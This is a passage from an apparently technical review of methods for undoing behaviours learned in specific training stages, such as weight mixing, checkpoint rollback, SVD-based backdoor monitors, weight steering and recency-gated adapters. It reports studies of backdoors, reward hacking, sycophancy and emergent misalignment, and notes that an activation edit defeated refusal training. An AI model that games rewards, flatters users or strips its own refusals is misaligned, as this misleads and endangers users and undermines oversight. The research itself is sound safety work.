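The first three columns of results are for the mathematics test. Up to a share of 0.4, the model almost never writes a separate reasoning passage, although its mathematics improves. By 0.6, it always writes one. After that, the main change is that the answers get longer, and going from 0.8 to 1 adds 5,000 tokens without improving the score.

A steady change inside the model can produce a jump like this. Suppose the model begins a reasoning passage with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a score that rises evenly from −23 to 23 as the share goes from 0 to 1. At a share of 0.4, x is −4.6 and the probability is 1%. At 0.5 the probability is 50%, and at 0.6 it is 99%. The scores are invented, but the resulting probabilities are close to the measured percentages.

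A developer removing a behaviour might therefore see no effect from a 30% mix and wrongly conclude that mixing doesn't work. The tipping point also differs between models. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wu and colleagues found that the middle phase fell between 0.5 and 0.8.

At a share of 0.5, the mixed model followed instructions 68.8% of the time, well below either parent. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to instructions that limit the answer's length, because the mixed models wrote much longer answers on this test than the Instruct version did.

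### Mixing compared with stopping early

If a stage gradually makes a model worse, the developer could stop it early instead of averaging the weights afterwards. Early stopping keeps what the model learned first at full strength, while averaging keeps everything it learned during the stage, but in a weaker form.

At about the same held-out loss, 2.25, Pandey could extract 71% of the planted numbers from the model that had stopped training early and 7% from the mixed one. Presumably the model memorised the numbers quickly, before training stopped, while even a modest weakening from mixing was enough to break the exact sequences.

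Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar advantage for a different problem. Fine-tuning on mathematics makes a model more likely to get a question right in one attempt, but it also makes the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts help less. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each of two questions solves each one within four attempts about 94% of the time. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has the same average on a single attempt, but does no better with more attempts.

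In their main experiments, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small models for ten passes through the data, then averaged the weights saved after the first pass with weights saved later. With suitable proportions, the averaged model beat the final model on single attempts and the early model on repeated attempts. Stopping early preserved variety in the model's answers but lowered accuracy on single attempts. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the early or final model.

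Some of mixing's advantage over stopping training halfway may come from the stopped model missing the smaller updates at the end of a normal run. A fairer comparison would use a run planned to be shorter from the start. But the developer would need to know the right length for that run in advance, whereas they can try many mixes after training has finished.

### One number for everything in the stage

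Suppose a stage's weight change is the sum of a wanted part g and an unwanted part b. With α again as the share of the change that the developer removes, mixing gives

θ(α) = θ_before + (1 − α)(g + b)

With α = 0.3, the model keeps 70% of both g and b, and no choice of α changes the ratio between them. Mixing can separate two behaviours only when they respond differently to the same reduction, as when a planted number disappears but ordinary text prediction survives. If the unwanted behaviour withstands the reduction better, the wanted one disappears first. This may have happened to the safety training in Gemma and Qwen.

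One response is to vary α by layer. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into three groups and averaged the weights of one group at a time. Averaging the first eight layers improved both reward and reading comprehension, while averaging the other groups gave different trade-offs. They attribute the improvement to early layers handling basic features of language that both kinds of task use.

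They then searched for the three ratios that gave the highest reward while holding the average ratio fixed. Using three ratios consistently beat using one. Dividing the model into six or nine groups still helped, but slightly less than three, probably because the search began to overfit to the reward. The method raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a public assistant, against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are relative to the unmixed assistant, so they don't show how much came from giving layers different ratios.

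Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of layers affects which behaviour carries over. They mixed in 80% of the Thinking weights in only some of the model's 36 layers. When they mixed only the first 12 layers, the model never wrote a reasoning passage, and its mathematics score fell to 42.5%. When they mixed the last 24, it always wrote one and scored 69.5%. When they mixed only the last 12, it wrote one 31% of the time.

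Layer-wise mixing can therefore be more selective, but the search needs a measure of what to remove. Lin and colleagues' search maximises the reward, so if the reward is faulty, like the one that encouraged ChatGPT's goblins, the search will favour ratios that preserve the unwanted behaviour. A developer could instead search using a test for that behaviour, but even this would not separate good and bad changes that lie in the same layers.

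### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) gives reward hacking as a reason to average a model's weights after RLHF with its weights from before, and names sycophancy as one possible result of reward hacking. The paper judges the method by how much reward the model earned for a given drift from its original outputs. A better score on that measure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model flatters people less.

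No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to mix checkpoints from before and after a training stage and then measure sycophancy. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on reward hacking. Their paper, *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studies programs that pass small tests but are too slow for large ones. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one with a loose reward that checked only small inputs and one with a strict reward that included large inputs, and then mixed the two models' weights.

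As the share of the strict model rose, fewer programs on hard problems ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved barely changed, so mixing had reduced the exploit without making the model able to solve the problems properly. Continuing past the strict model further reduced the number of slow programs, and where both models solved a problem, the new program ran 1.14 times faster on average. Going too far made the model run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

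Both models had been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the difference between them left out much of what that training had taught. Zheng and colleagues consider this essential, because otherwise the direction would combine several changes. A developer who has only the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would get such a combined direction, and would need a second training run with a different reward to isolate the exploit.

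Sycophancy may be harder still to separate from useful behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing about 1,000 weights selected to suppress sycophancy also changed how models revised their answers based on information in the prompt. When the researchers selected weights to suppress updating from reliable sources, about a third were the same ones, while a control selection based on recalling facts overlapped much less. The two sets are still far from identical, since repeating the sycophancy selection with different random samples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%. Even so, weakening a model's deference to users may also make it less willing to accept a correction from a reliable source.

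## Removing broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It is an easier test for removal methods than sycophancy is, because the experimenter chose the training that caused it and has the checkpoints from before and after that training.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The broad effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was requested for a security class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement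 learning that rewarded bad advice.

Most of these experiments ask the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and have another model grade the answers. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Rates from different papers are not comparable because they depend heavily on the questions. Betley's team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

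The effect is also less universal than it first seemed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Training on bad advice can misalign smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time.

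Rollback removes the misalignment completely, and it doesn't matter if the model also loses its skill at writing insecure code. It is harder to remove the misalignment while keeping the narrow skill, which stands in for something useful.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a date within the fine-tuning stage. They saved checkpoints throughout the 40 updates and found the last one at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. These are the seven runs in which misalignment appeared:

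| Model | Last safe update | Share of the coding skill already learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven cases, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill before the misalignment appeared. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint therefore works well here, provided the developer saved one every few updates. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

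A checkpoint that passes the test may still have changed. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained model, although DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint still behaved well. The two kinds of learning were also harder to separate when the training data was bad medical advice, which is closer to the misaligned behaviour than code is. With that data, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

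### Splitting the weight change into directions

A developer who has no checkpoint from inside the stage can use only the difference between the models before and after the stage. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split this difference into parts and treat the largest parts as the behaviours the stage added.

A model's layers contain matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. Write ΔW for the checkpoint difference in one matrix. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra, rewrites it as a sum:

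ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part pushes the output in the direction u when the input resembles the pattern v, and σ sets the strength of the push. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. If fine-tuning taught a model to obey any request containing a secret word, v₁ might be the pattern that the word produces and u₁ a push towards compliance.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They record the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction while the model handles ordinary conversations. If an input produces a similarity outside the recorded range, the method flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

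False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in any one direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that the nth input causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate should be lower, because one odd input often sets records in several directions at once.

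They tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and on models that other researchers had trained to forget or block something.

| Model | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93 to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor from LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2 to 0.4% |
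| Backdoor from LoRA, a fifth trigger type | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking (RMU) | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The backdoor result was probably weak because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. BEAT, a rival method that doesn't look inside the model, caught at most 32% of the requests that triggered the backdoors from reinforcement learning, at a false alarm rate of 2%.

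When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. In a million conversations with ten attacks among them, a rate of 0.5% produces about 5,000 false alarms. The monitor is more useful for showing an auditor where to look than for blocking users automatically.

The directions can also serve for removal. When an input raises an alarm along u, the developer can delete that component from the activations a:

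a_new = a − (a·u)u

This edit cancels part of what the training stage did, whether good or bad. Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77% of the original hazardous biology score in the model trained to forget that subject. In the model trained to block harmful content, the same kind of edit plus a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10% to 82%.

Having the earlier checkpoint clearly helped. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the final weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. But the strongest directions don't reveal everything a stage taught. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the descriptions of the directions they examined mentioned politics.

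They did not test emergently misaligned models. Such models may be unusually easy to interpret, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on unrelated text. Researchers ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, some of them emergently misaligned, and their original versions on random web pages. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false baking tips, it pointed to words such as "Cake" and "Culinary". An AI agent that could see these differences and had five exchanges with the models identified the broad subject 97% of the time. An agent that could not see them identified it 12% of the time, even with 50 exchanges.

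The researchers warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for models that have had ordinary post-training. They suspect overfitting, because when they mixed one model's fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. A real post-training stage contains many kinds of data, so a bad component would probably be much harder to find.

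### Subtracting a trait

Decomposition leaves the developer to work out what each direction does. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* introduces contrastive weight steering, which starts from a named trait. The team fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite. They produced both sets of answers by instructing a model to behave in that way, then left the instruction out of the training data. With θ₊ and θ₋ as the two copies' weights, the direction for the trait is

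w = θ₊ − θ₋

and the edited model is

θ_new = θ + kw

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. Unlike ordinary negation, subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the changes that both copies share. If learning to write short answers raises one weight by 0.5 in both copies, that weight's entry in w is 0. If another weight rises by 0.4 in the flattering copy and falls by 0.4 in the blunt one, its entry is 0.8.

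The usual alternative to weight steering is activation steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Weight steering worked better on sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, especially at changing what the model said and not only its tone. The team also trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the correct answer, then tested it with suggestions that were always wrong. Weight steering again did more to stop the model from agreeing.

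In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to answer every school mathematics question, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written in the same style. Weight steering worked, even though its examples were all blatantly harmful questions of a different kind. Activation steering built from the same examples failed. However, mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning also generalised surprisingly well.

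According to the paper, weight steering could reduce sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced while preserving the gains on the task. However, the team measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and used fairly simple tasks and only one form of activation steering. They also caution that the method may remove only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise.

In the main misalignment experiments, the team made models worse by adding an "evil" direction. To detect emergent misalignment, they measured how closely that direction matched the weight change from a fine-tuning run. With a few exceptions, this separated the harmful fine-tunes from the harmless ones without needing any bad answers from the model. Knowing when the misalignment was acquired is useful here because the comparison needs the weights from before and after the suspect stage. Schreiber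 and Goldstein point out that the evidence so far only covers models with up to 7 billion weights.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to remove emergent misalignment from the weights and failed. Nadaf identified a small set of activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. In three misaligned versions of the model, only 0.3% of the weight change corresponded to these directions, and subtracting that part did not reduce the misalignment. A second edit removed the directions from the matrices that write to the activations. Afterwards, the same dose of the persona still made the model misaligned, and about 97% of the directions the edit was meant to remove had formed again.

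These failures do not rule out contrastive weight steering. Nadaf used a simple rule to translate activation directions into weight changes, and the result barely overlapped with the direction of the actual misalignment. A direction learned by fine-tuning might overlap more. In this part of the work, Nadaf also judged the edits only by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, not by grading free answers.

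Editing the activations has worked better. Vetter and colleagues compared misaligned models with copies fine-tuned on good advice, and looked for features that differed. In Gemma 2, pushing the activations away from one such feature cut misaligned answers to about 1%. Nadaf removed the persona directions from an already misaligned model's activations, but this eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf had chosen those directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the difference in results may mean that comparing models after harmful fine-tuning helps to find more effective directions. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and edits.

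### Repairing the model with correct answers

Further training is simpler, and it has worked very well on standard tests. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

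Training on health advice repaired the model less thoroughly than training on secure code, leaving it more likely to write insecure code. The OpenAI team suggests that data from the original subject reverses more of the bad training, while data from another subject mainly stops its effects from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates.

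In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) asked which training data removes the misalignment. Epifano started with a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model fine-tuned on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then trained it for another 107 updates on one of three sets of 1,712 examples.

| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
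| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Correct answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |

The model had scored 85.5 for medical answers before the bad fine-tuning, and even the best repair did not fully restore that score. Ordinary chat removed about half of the misalignment, and correct medical answers removed nearly all of it. The correct answers worked about equally well whether or not they addressed the questions in the bad data. A developer can therefore repair such a model without an earlier checkpoint or the bad examples, as long as they know what subject the bad data covered. Knowing which training stage caused the problem is one way to find the subject.

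It is unclear how fast this kind of repair is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the effect. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Epifano had matched the ordinary chat to the corrected answers in length, so length is unlikely to explain why the corrections worked so much better than the chat.

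A more serious concern is that the standard questions may miss remaining misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data, the rate was about ten times higher. The rate was still only 0.41%, so the chat training had removed most of the misalignment even with that prompt.

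Mixing good and bad data in a single stage hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. This matters for Epifano's results because the model Epifano tested also learned from a mixture, and none of the test prompts resembled the bad data.

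### Deleting the bad examples or correcting them

A developer who still has the training data can repeat the bad stage with better examples. Deleting every bad example should prevent the problem, but the developer may find only some of them. Epifano therefore randomly selected some of the 6,849 bad medical answers and repeated the fine-tuning from the clean model, either without those examples or with corrected answers in their place. With no changes to the data, 28.5% of the model's answers were misaligned.

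| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion does little partly because it barely changes the mixture. Bad answers start as half of the data. Deleting a quarter of them lowers their share to 43%, and deleting half lowers it to 33%. In the OpenAI experiments, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment. Correcting the same fractions lowers the bad share further, to 37.5% and 25%, because the total number of examples stays the same.

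Correction also adds good medical answers, which seem to help by themselves. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them gave 29.6%, so new wording alone didn't help. Correction also beat deletion by 5 percentage points in Gemma 4 and by 15 with bad financial advice.

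Epifano then tried the same comparison on reward hacking. The model learned from 605 examples of gaming a task's scoring, mixed with harmless data, and its hacking score on new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples changed the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21.0, just short of the 21.3 Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for success. This model never became broadly misaligned, so the result applies only to reward hacking.

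All of these experiments used small adapters and three runs per condition, and several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, they show that knowing the training stage only narrows the search. The developer still had to find the bad examples among the 13,698 from that stage. Epifano's attempt to trace misalignment back to individual examples took about 12 hours on an H100 chip and failed its validation test. Asking a language model to rate the content of each answer cost a few dollars and gave a better selection of examples to correct.

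### A character the model already knew

A model fine-tuned only on insecure code sees no examples of praising Nazis in that data, so it must have learned to do this earlier. Wang and colleagues looked for the source with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text and compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

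They conclude that pretraining probably teaches a model to write as many different characters, some of them malicious. Playing a malicious character makes bad advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour. The reinforcement learning results fit this account. A reward is a single number, which seems too little information to teach a new character but could be enough to select an existing one.

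In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues found signs of such characters very early in training. They had checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B continue stories about a character who was either evil or harmless, and took the average difference in activations between the two as an "evil" direction. They could extract a working direction after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations still made its answers more evil. They found the same for sycophancy.

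On this account, the model learned the character in pretraining and began to use it during fine-tuning. Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning data often brings out a behaviour the model already has. Epifano cites work by Lee and colleagues, who studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 picked up in supervised fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the examples that seemed most responsible did no better than removing random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the data elicited the behaviours rather than teaching them.

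Nadaf's experiments provide more direct evidence that the character comes before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the model before the harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, Nadaf extracted the persona directions from a finished assistant, so they could have formed in post-training.

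A model can also write an evil character without being disposed to act like one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to ask for the character before they could find its direction. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The model may learn the character from stories, but examples of an assistant behaving badly seem to make the model adopt it.

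Returning to the assistant from before the fine-tuning therefore removes the behaviour, since that assistant gave no misaligned answers in Nadaf's tests. But it had already learned the character, and fine-tuning on another set of bad examples could bring the character out again. Removing the character by date would mean returning almost to the start of pretraining.

Suppressing broad misalignment during fine-tuning also has drawbacks. Nadaf's successful intervention stopped the model from learning the narrow task as well, though that task was itself to give bad advice. A milder intervention, which only restricted where fine-tuning could change the weights, reduced misalignment slightly and left the model much less able to portray a competent villain on request. A novelist using the model would miss that ability, though a developer may be glad to lose it.

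## Detecting when something was learned, and routing by it

The removals described so far rely on the developer's training records or on examples of the behaviour, but some of a model's training history may also be readable from the finished model. Its activations carry a recency signal, which is information about how recently the model trained on whatever a prompt mentions.

### Dating invented names

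In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this signal in a model whose training order they controlled. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, such as "xyzab" for Cleopatra, so that nothing the model had read about these people in pretraining could reveal a date. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, going through each group's data five times. The training questions covered simple facts, such as where "xyzab" lived. They then asked the model a new kind of question, such as what "xyzab" means, and recorded its activations just before the answer.

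Averaging these activations within each group gave six points. On a suitably chosen plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Three more runs with different names and wording gave lines roughly parallel to the first. The team suspects that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, because a direction created by fine-tuning would probably have differed from run to run.

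The averages line up neatly, but the activations for individual names overlap a lot. To test whether they could still tell when a single name was learned, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. They used 80% of the names from two groups for training and the rest for testing. The probe distinguished the first group from the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the older ones.

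When the team mixed all the groups together from the start of fine-tuning, the probe did no better than guessing, so it had not been relying on some accidental difference between the names. The team also matched early and late names on activation strength and on how sure the model was of its next word. The probe still did about as well as before at most positions in the text, so the signal is more than a measure of confidence.

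In a separate experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model in only two stages, then fine-tuned it to say which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of the fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to use the signal in its answers, though the experiment doesn't show that models normally do.

### What else moves the signal

The signal most closely matches the date the model was last exposed to a behaviour. When the team trained the model again on one of the older groups, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line. Sometimes the retraining also moved later groups in the same direction and reversed their order. An old fault that turns up again in a later dataset would therefore look new.

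Training on a group's data 15 times instead of five also moved its average further towards the recent end. The groups stayed in the same order, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a big enough difference in the amount of training would reverse it. Names the model has never seen are at the other end of the line. By the fourth stage, the first group had moved so close to them that the two were indistinguishable on this line, although measuring along a different direction separated them.

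Further training on mixed data weakens the signal. After 30 more passes through all six groups shuffled together, the probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the last had dropped to about 63%. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%. The remaining signal is surprising because the model had by then seen all the groups equally recently. The researchers have no precise account of what the signal measures. They trained a new probe at each point, so a developer who kept using one probe might get less accurate results.

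The most serious limit for removal is that the signal shows when the model trained on a name much more reliably than when it learned a particular fact about that name. In another test, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. The probe correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training then erased even that signal. In the refund deadline example, a probe might show that the model had recently trained on text about the company, but probably not when it had learned the 14-day figure.

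The probe reached about 85% on the largest model in the study, which had 8 billion weights. All the data consisted of facts, so the study doesn't show whether behaviours also carry a signal of when they were learned. Flattery, for example, has no name to look up. If ChatGPT flatters a user who has written an essay about Cleopatra, the signal presumably reflects when the model last trained on text about Cleopatra, rather than when it learned to flatter.

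A direction calculated from only the last two groups also put the earlier four in the right order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that someone able to fine-tune a model might use such a direction to recover the order of its pretraining data, but they have not tried it. This method might eventually help people outside the companies, who have no training records.

### Turning down recent learning

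Suppose a developer trains a separate adapter in each stage after pretraining and leaves the main weights alone. Recency-weighted routing would then give recently trained adapters less weight when the model runs. For one layer of the model, the calculation is

h′ = Wh + g₁(x)A₁B₁h + g₂(x)A₂B₂h + … + g_K(x)A_KB_Kh

Here h is the list of activations entering the layer, W contains the main weights, and A_kB_k is the adapter from stage k of K. The gate g_k(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that adapter to use for the prompt x. With every gate at 1, the model runs as trained.

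The developer could set the gates by age alone, for example with

g_k = 1 − r/2^(K−k)

where r is the reduction for the newest stage. With four stages and r = 0.8, the gates from oldest to newest are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Such gates are the same for every prompt, so the developer can multiply them out once and add the results to the main weights. This makes the method weight interpolation with a separate ratio for each stage. A developer with a checkpoint from the end of every stage could do the same thing without any adapters, and with the same drawback that good and bad changes shrink together.

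A gate that depends on the prompt offers something new. If p_k(x) is a probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt touches material from stage k, the developer can set

g_k(x) = 1 − p_k(x)

The adapter then stays on for most prompts and fades only when the prompt seems to involve what that stage taught. But the probe takes activations from the middle or end of the network, which the adapters have already affected, so the model would have to process each prompt twice, first with every adapter on and then with the chosen gates.

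No published experiment seems to have tested this whole design on the training stages of a language model, but researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

### One adapter per stage

The closest test is S³T, from *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024). Like SISA, it divides fine-tuning data into slices. S³T first trains an adapter in the model's final layer on slice 1. It then freezes that adapter and trains one in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete data in slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones. No trace of slice 3 remains, because the first two adapters had finished training before the model saw it.

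Training with S³T reduced performance only slightly. After instruction fine-tuning with S³T, Llama-2-13B scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly higher on MMLU with S³T but about three points lower on a test of truthfulness.

Deleting a slice makes its adapter and every later one unusable, because the later adapters also learned from it. With four slices, deleting slice 4 leaves three usable adapters and deleting slice 1 leaves none, with an average of 1.5 across the four. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this loss by training several copies with the slices in rotated orders, such as 2, 3, 4, 1. With four rotations, each slice comes last in one copy, so a first deletion always leaves three usable adapters in that copy. But the stages of language-model training can't be rotated, because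 preference optimisation needs a model that already answers questions and so can't come before instruction tuning.

S³T switches off everything later, which makes it a rollback inside a single model. Recency-weighted routing would also let the developer switch off a middle stage and keep the later ones, but the later adapters learned their changes with the middle one on and may not work well without it.

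*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by training every part from scratch. It trains six small language models on web text from 2013 to 2024, each on a different two-year period. For a question about 2018, the system leaves out the models trained on later periods and averages the word probabilities of the others. Leaving out a model can't damage the rest, because they were trained separately.

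That independence lowers test scores. With all six parts switched on, the best version averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, barely above the result of picking the best single-period model for each test. One model trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. TiMoE's dates are also those on which a crawler collected the pages, so an old page may sit in a recent period, as Faro and colleagues point out. Nor do the dates record the order of training. A model can learn a 2014 fact on the last day of training, so TiMoE's dates would not help with a fault that entered during a particular stage.

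### A gate that depends on the prompt

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, built a gate of the second kind. Their method, O³, trains an adapter to answer questions about the forget set with random answers or replies such as "I don't know". A separate detector scores how closely each prompt resembles the forget set, and the score sets the adapter's weight:

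h′ = Wh + w(x)ABh

This gate switches on an adapter that suppresses an answer, whereas recency-weighted routing would switch off the adapter that learned it. Gao and colleagues report that, on seven datasets, their method balanced forgetting and retained ability better than the others they compared, without using any retained data. However, the detector learns to recognise the forget set's content, not its date. The original knowledge also stays in the main weights, so anyone who has them can bypass the suppression by leaving out the adapter.

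*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) points out that keeping a separate adapter for each task also uses more memory as adapters are added, and that choosing between them delays each answer. The paper instead trains the adapters to change the weights in directions at right angles to one another, then merges them permanently into the model. This may not be enough to prevent damage, though. In the robot experiments, skills whose task vectors were almost at right angles still broke when the developers subtracted one of those vectors.

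A gate also acts on every mistake its probe makes. Suppose 5% of prompts touch the unwanted material, and the probe is right 90% of the time both on those prompts and on the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, the probe correctly flags 450 of the 500 that touch the material and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 that don't. Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged prompts, or 32%, touch the material.

| Probe's accuracy on both kinds of prompt | Prompts touching the material | Correct alarms per 10,000 prompts | False alarms per 10,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are correct |
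|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 99% | 5% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 63% | 5% | 315 | 3,515 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The third row uses the accuracy that remained in *Fresh in Memory* after mixed training. Even the first row is optimistic, because its 90% accuracy came from distinguishing the oldest group from the newest, while a gate has to distinguish one stage from everything else the model has learned.

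The harm from a false alarm depends on which training stage the gate switches off. Most people won't notice the loss of an adapter that learned only about a few companies, but if the gate switches off instruction tuning, a tenth of ordinary requests go to a model that hasn't learned to follow them. A partial gate doesn't solve this. If the probe's probabilities are accurate and it gives all 1,400 prompts the same score, that score is 32%, so the gate leaves 68% of the adapter on for both harmful and harmless prompts. The developer can require stronger evidence before the gate closes, but then more of the unwanted material will get through.

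### Separating by label while the model trains

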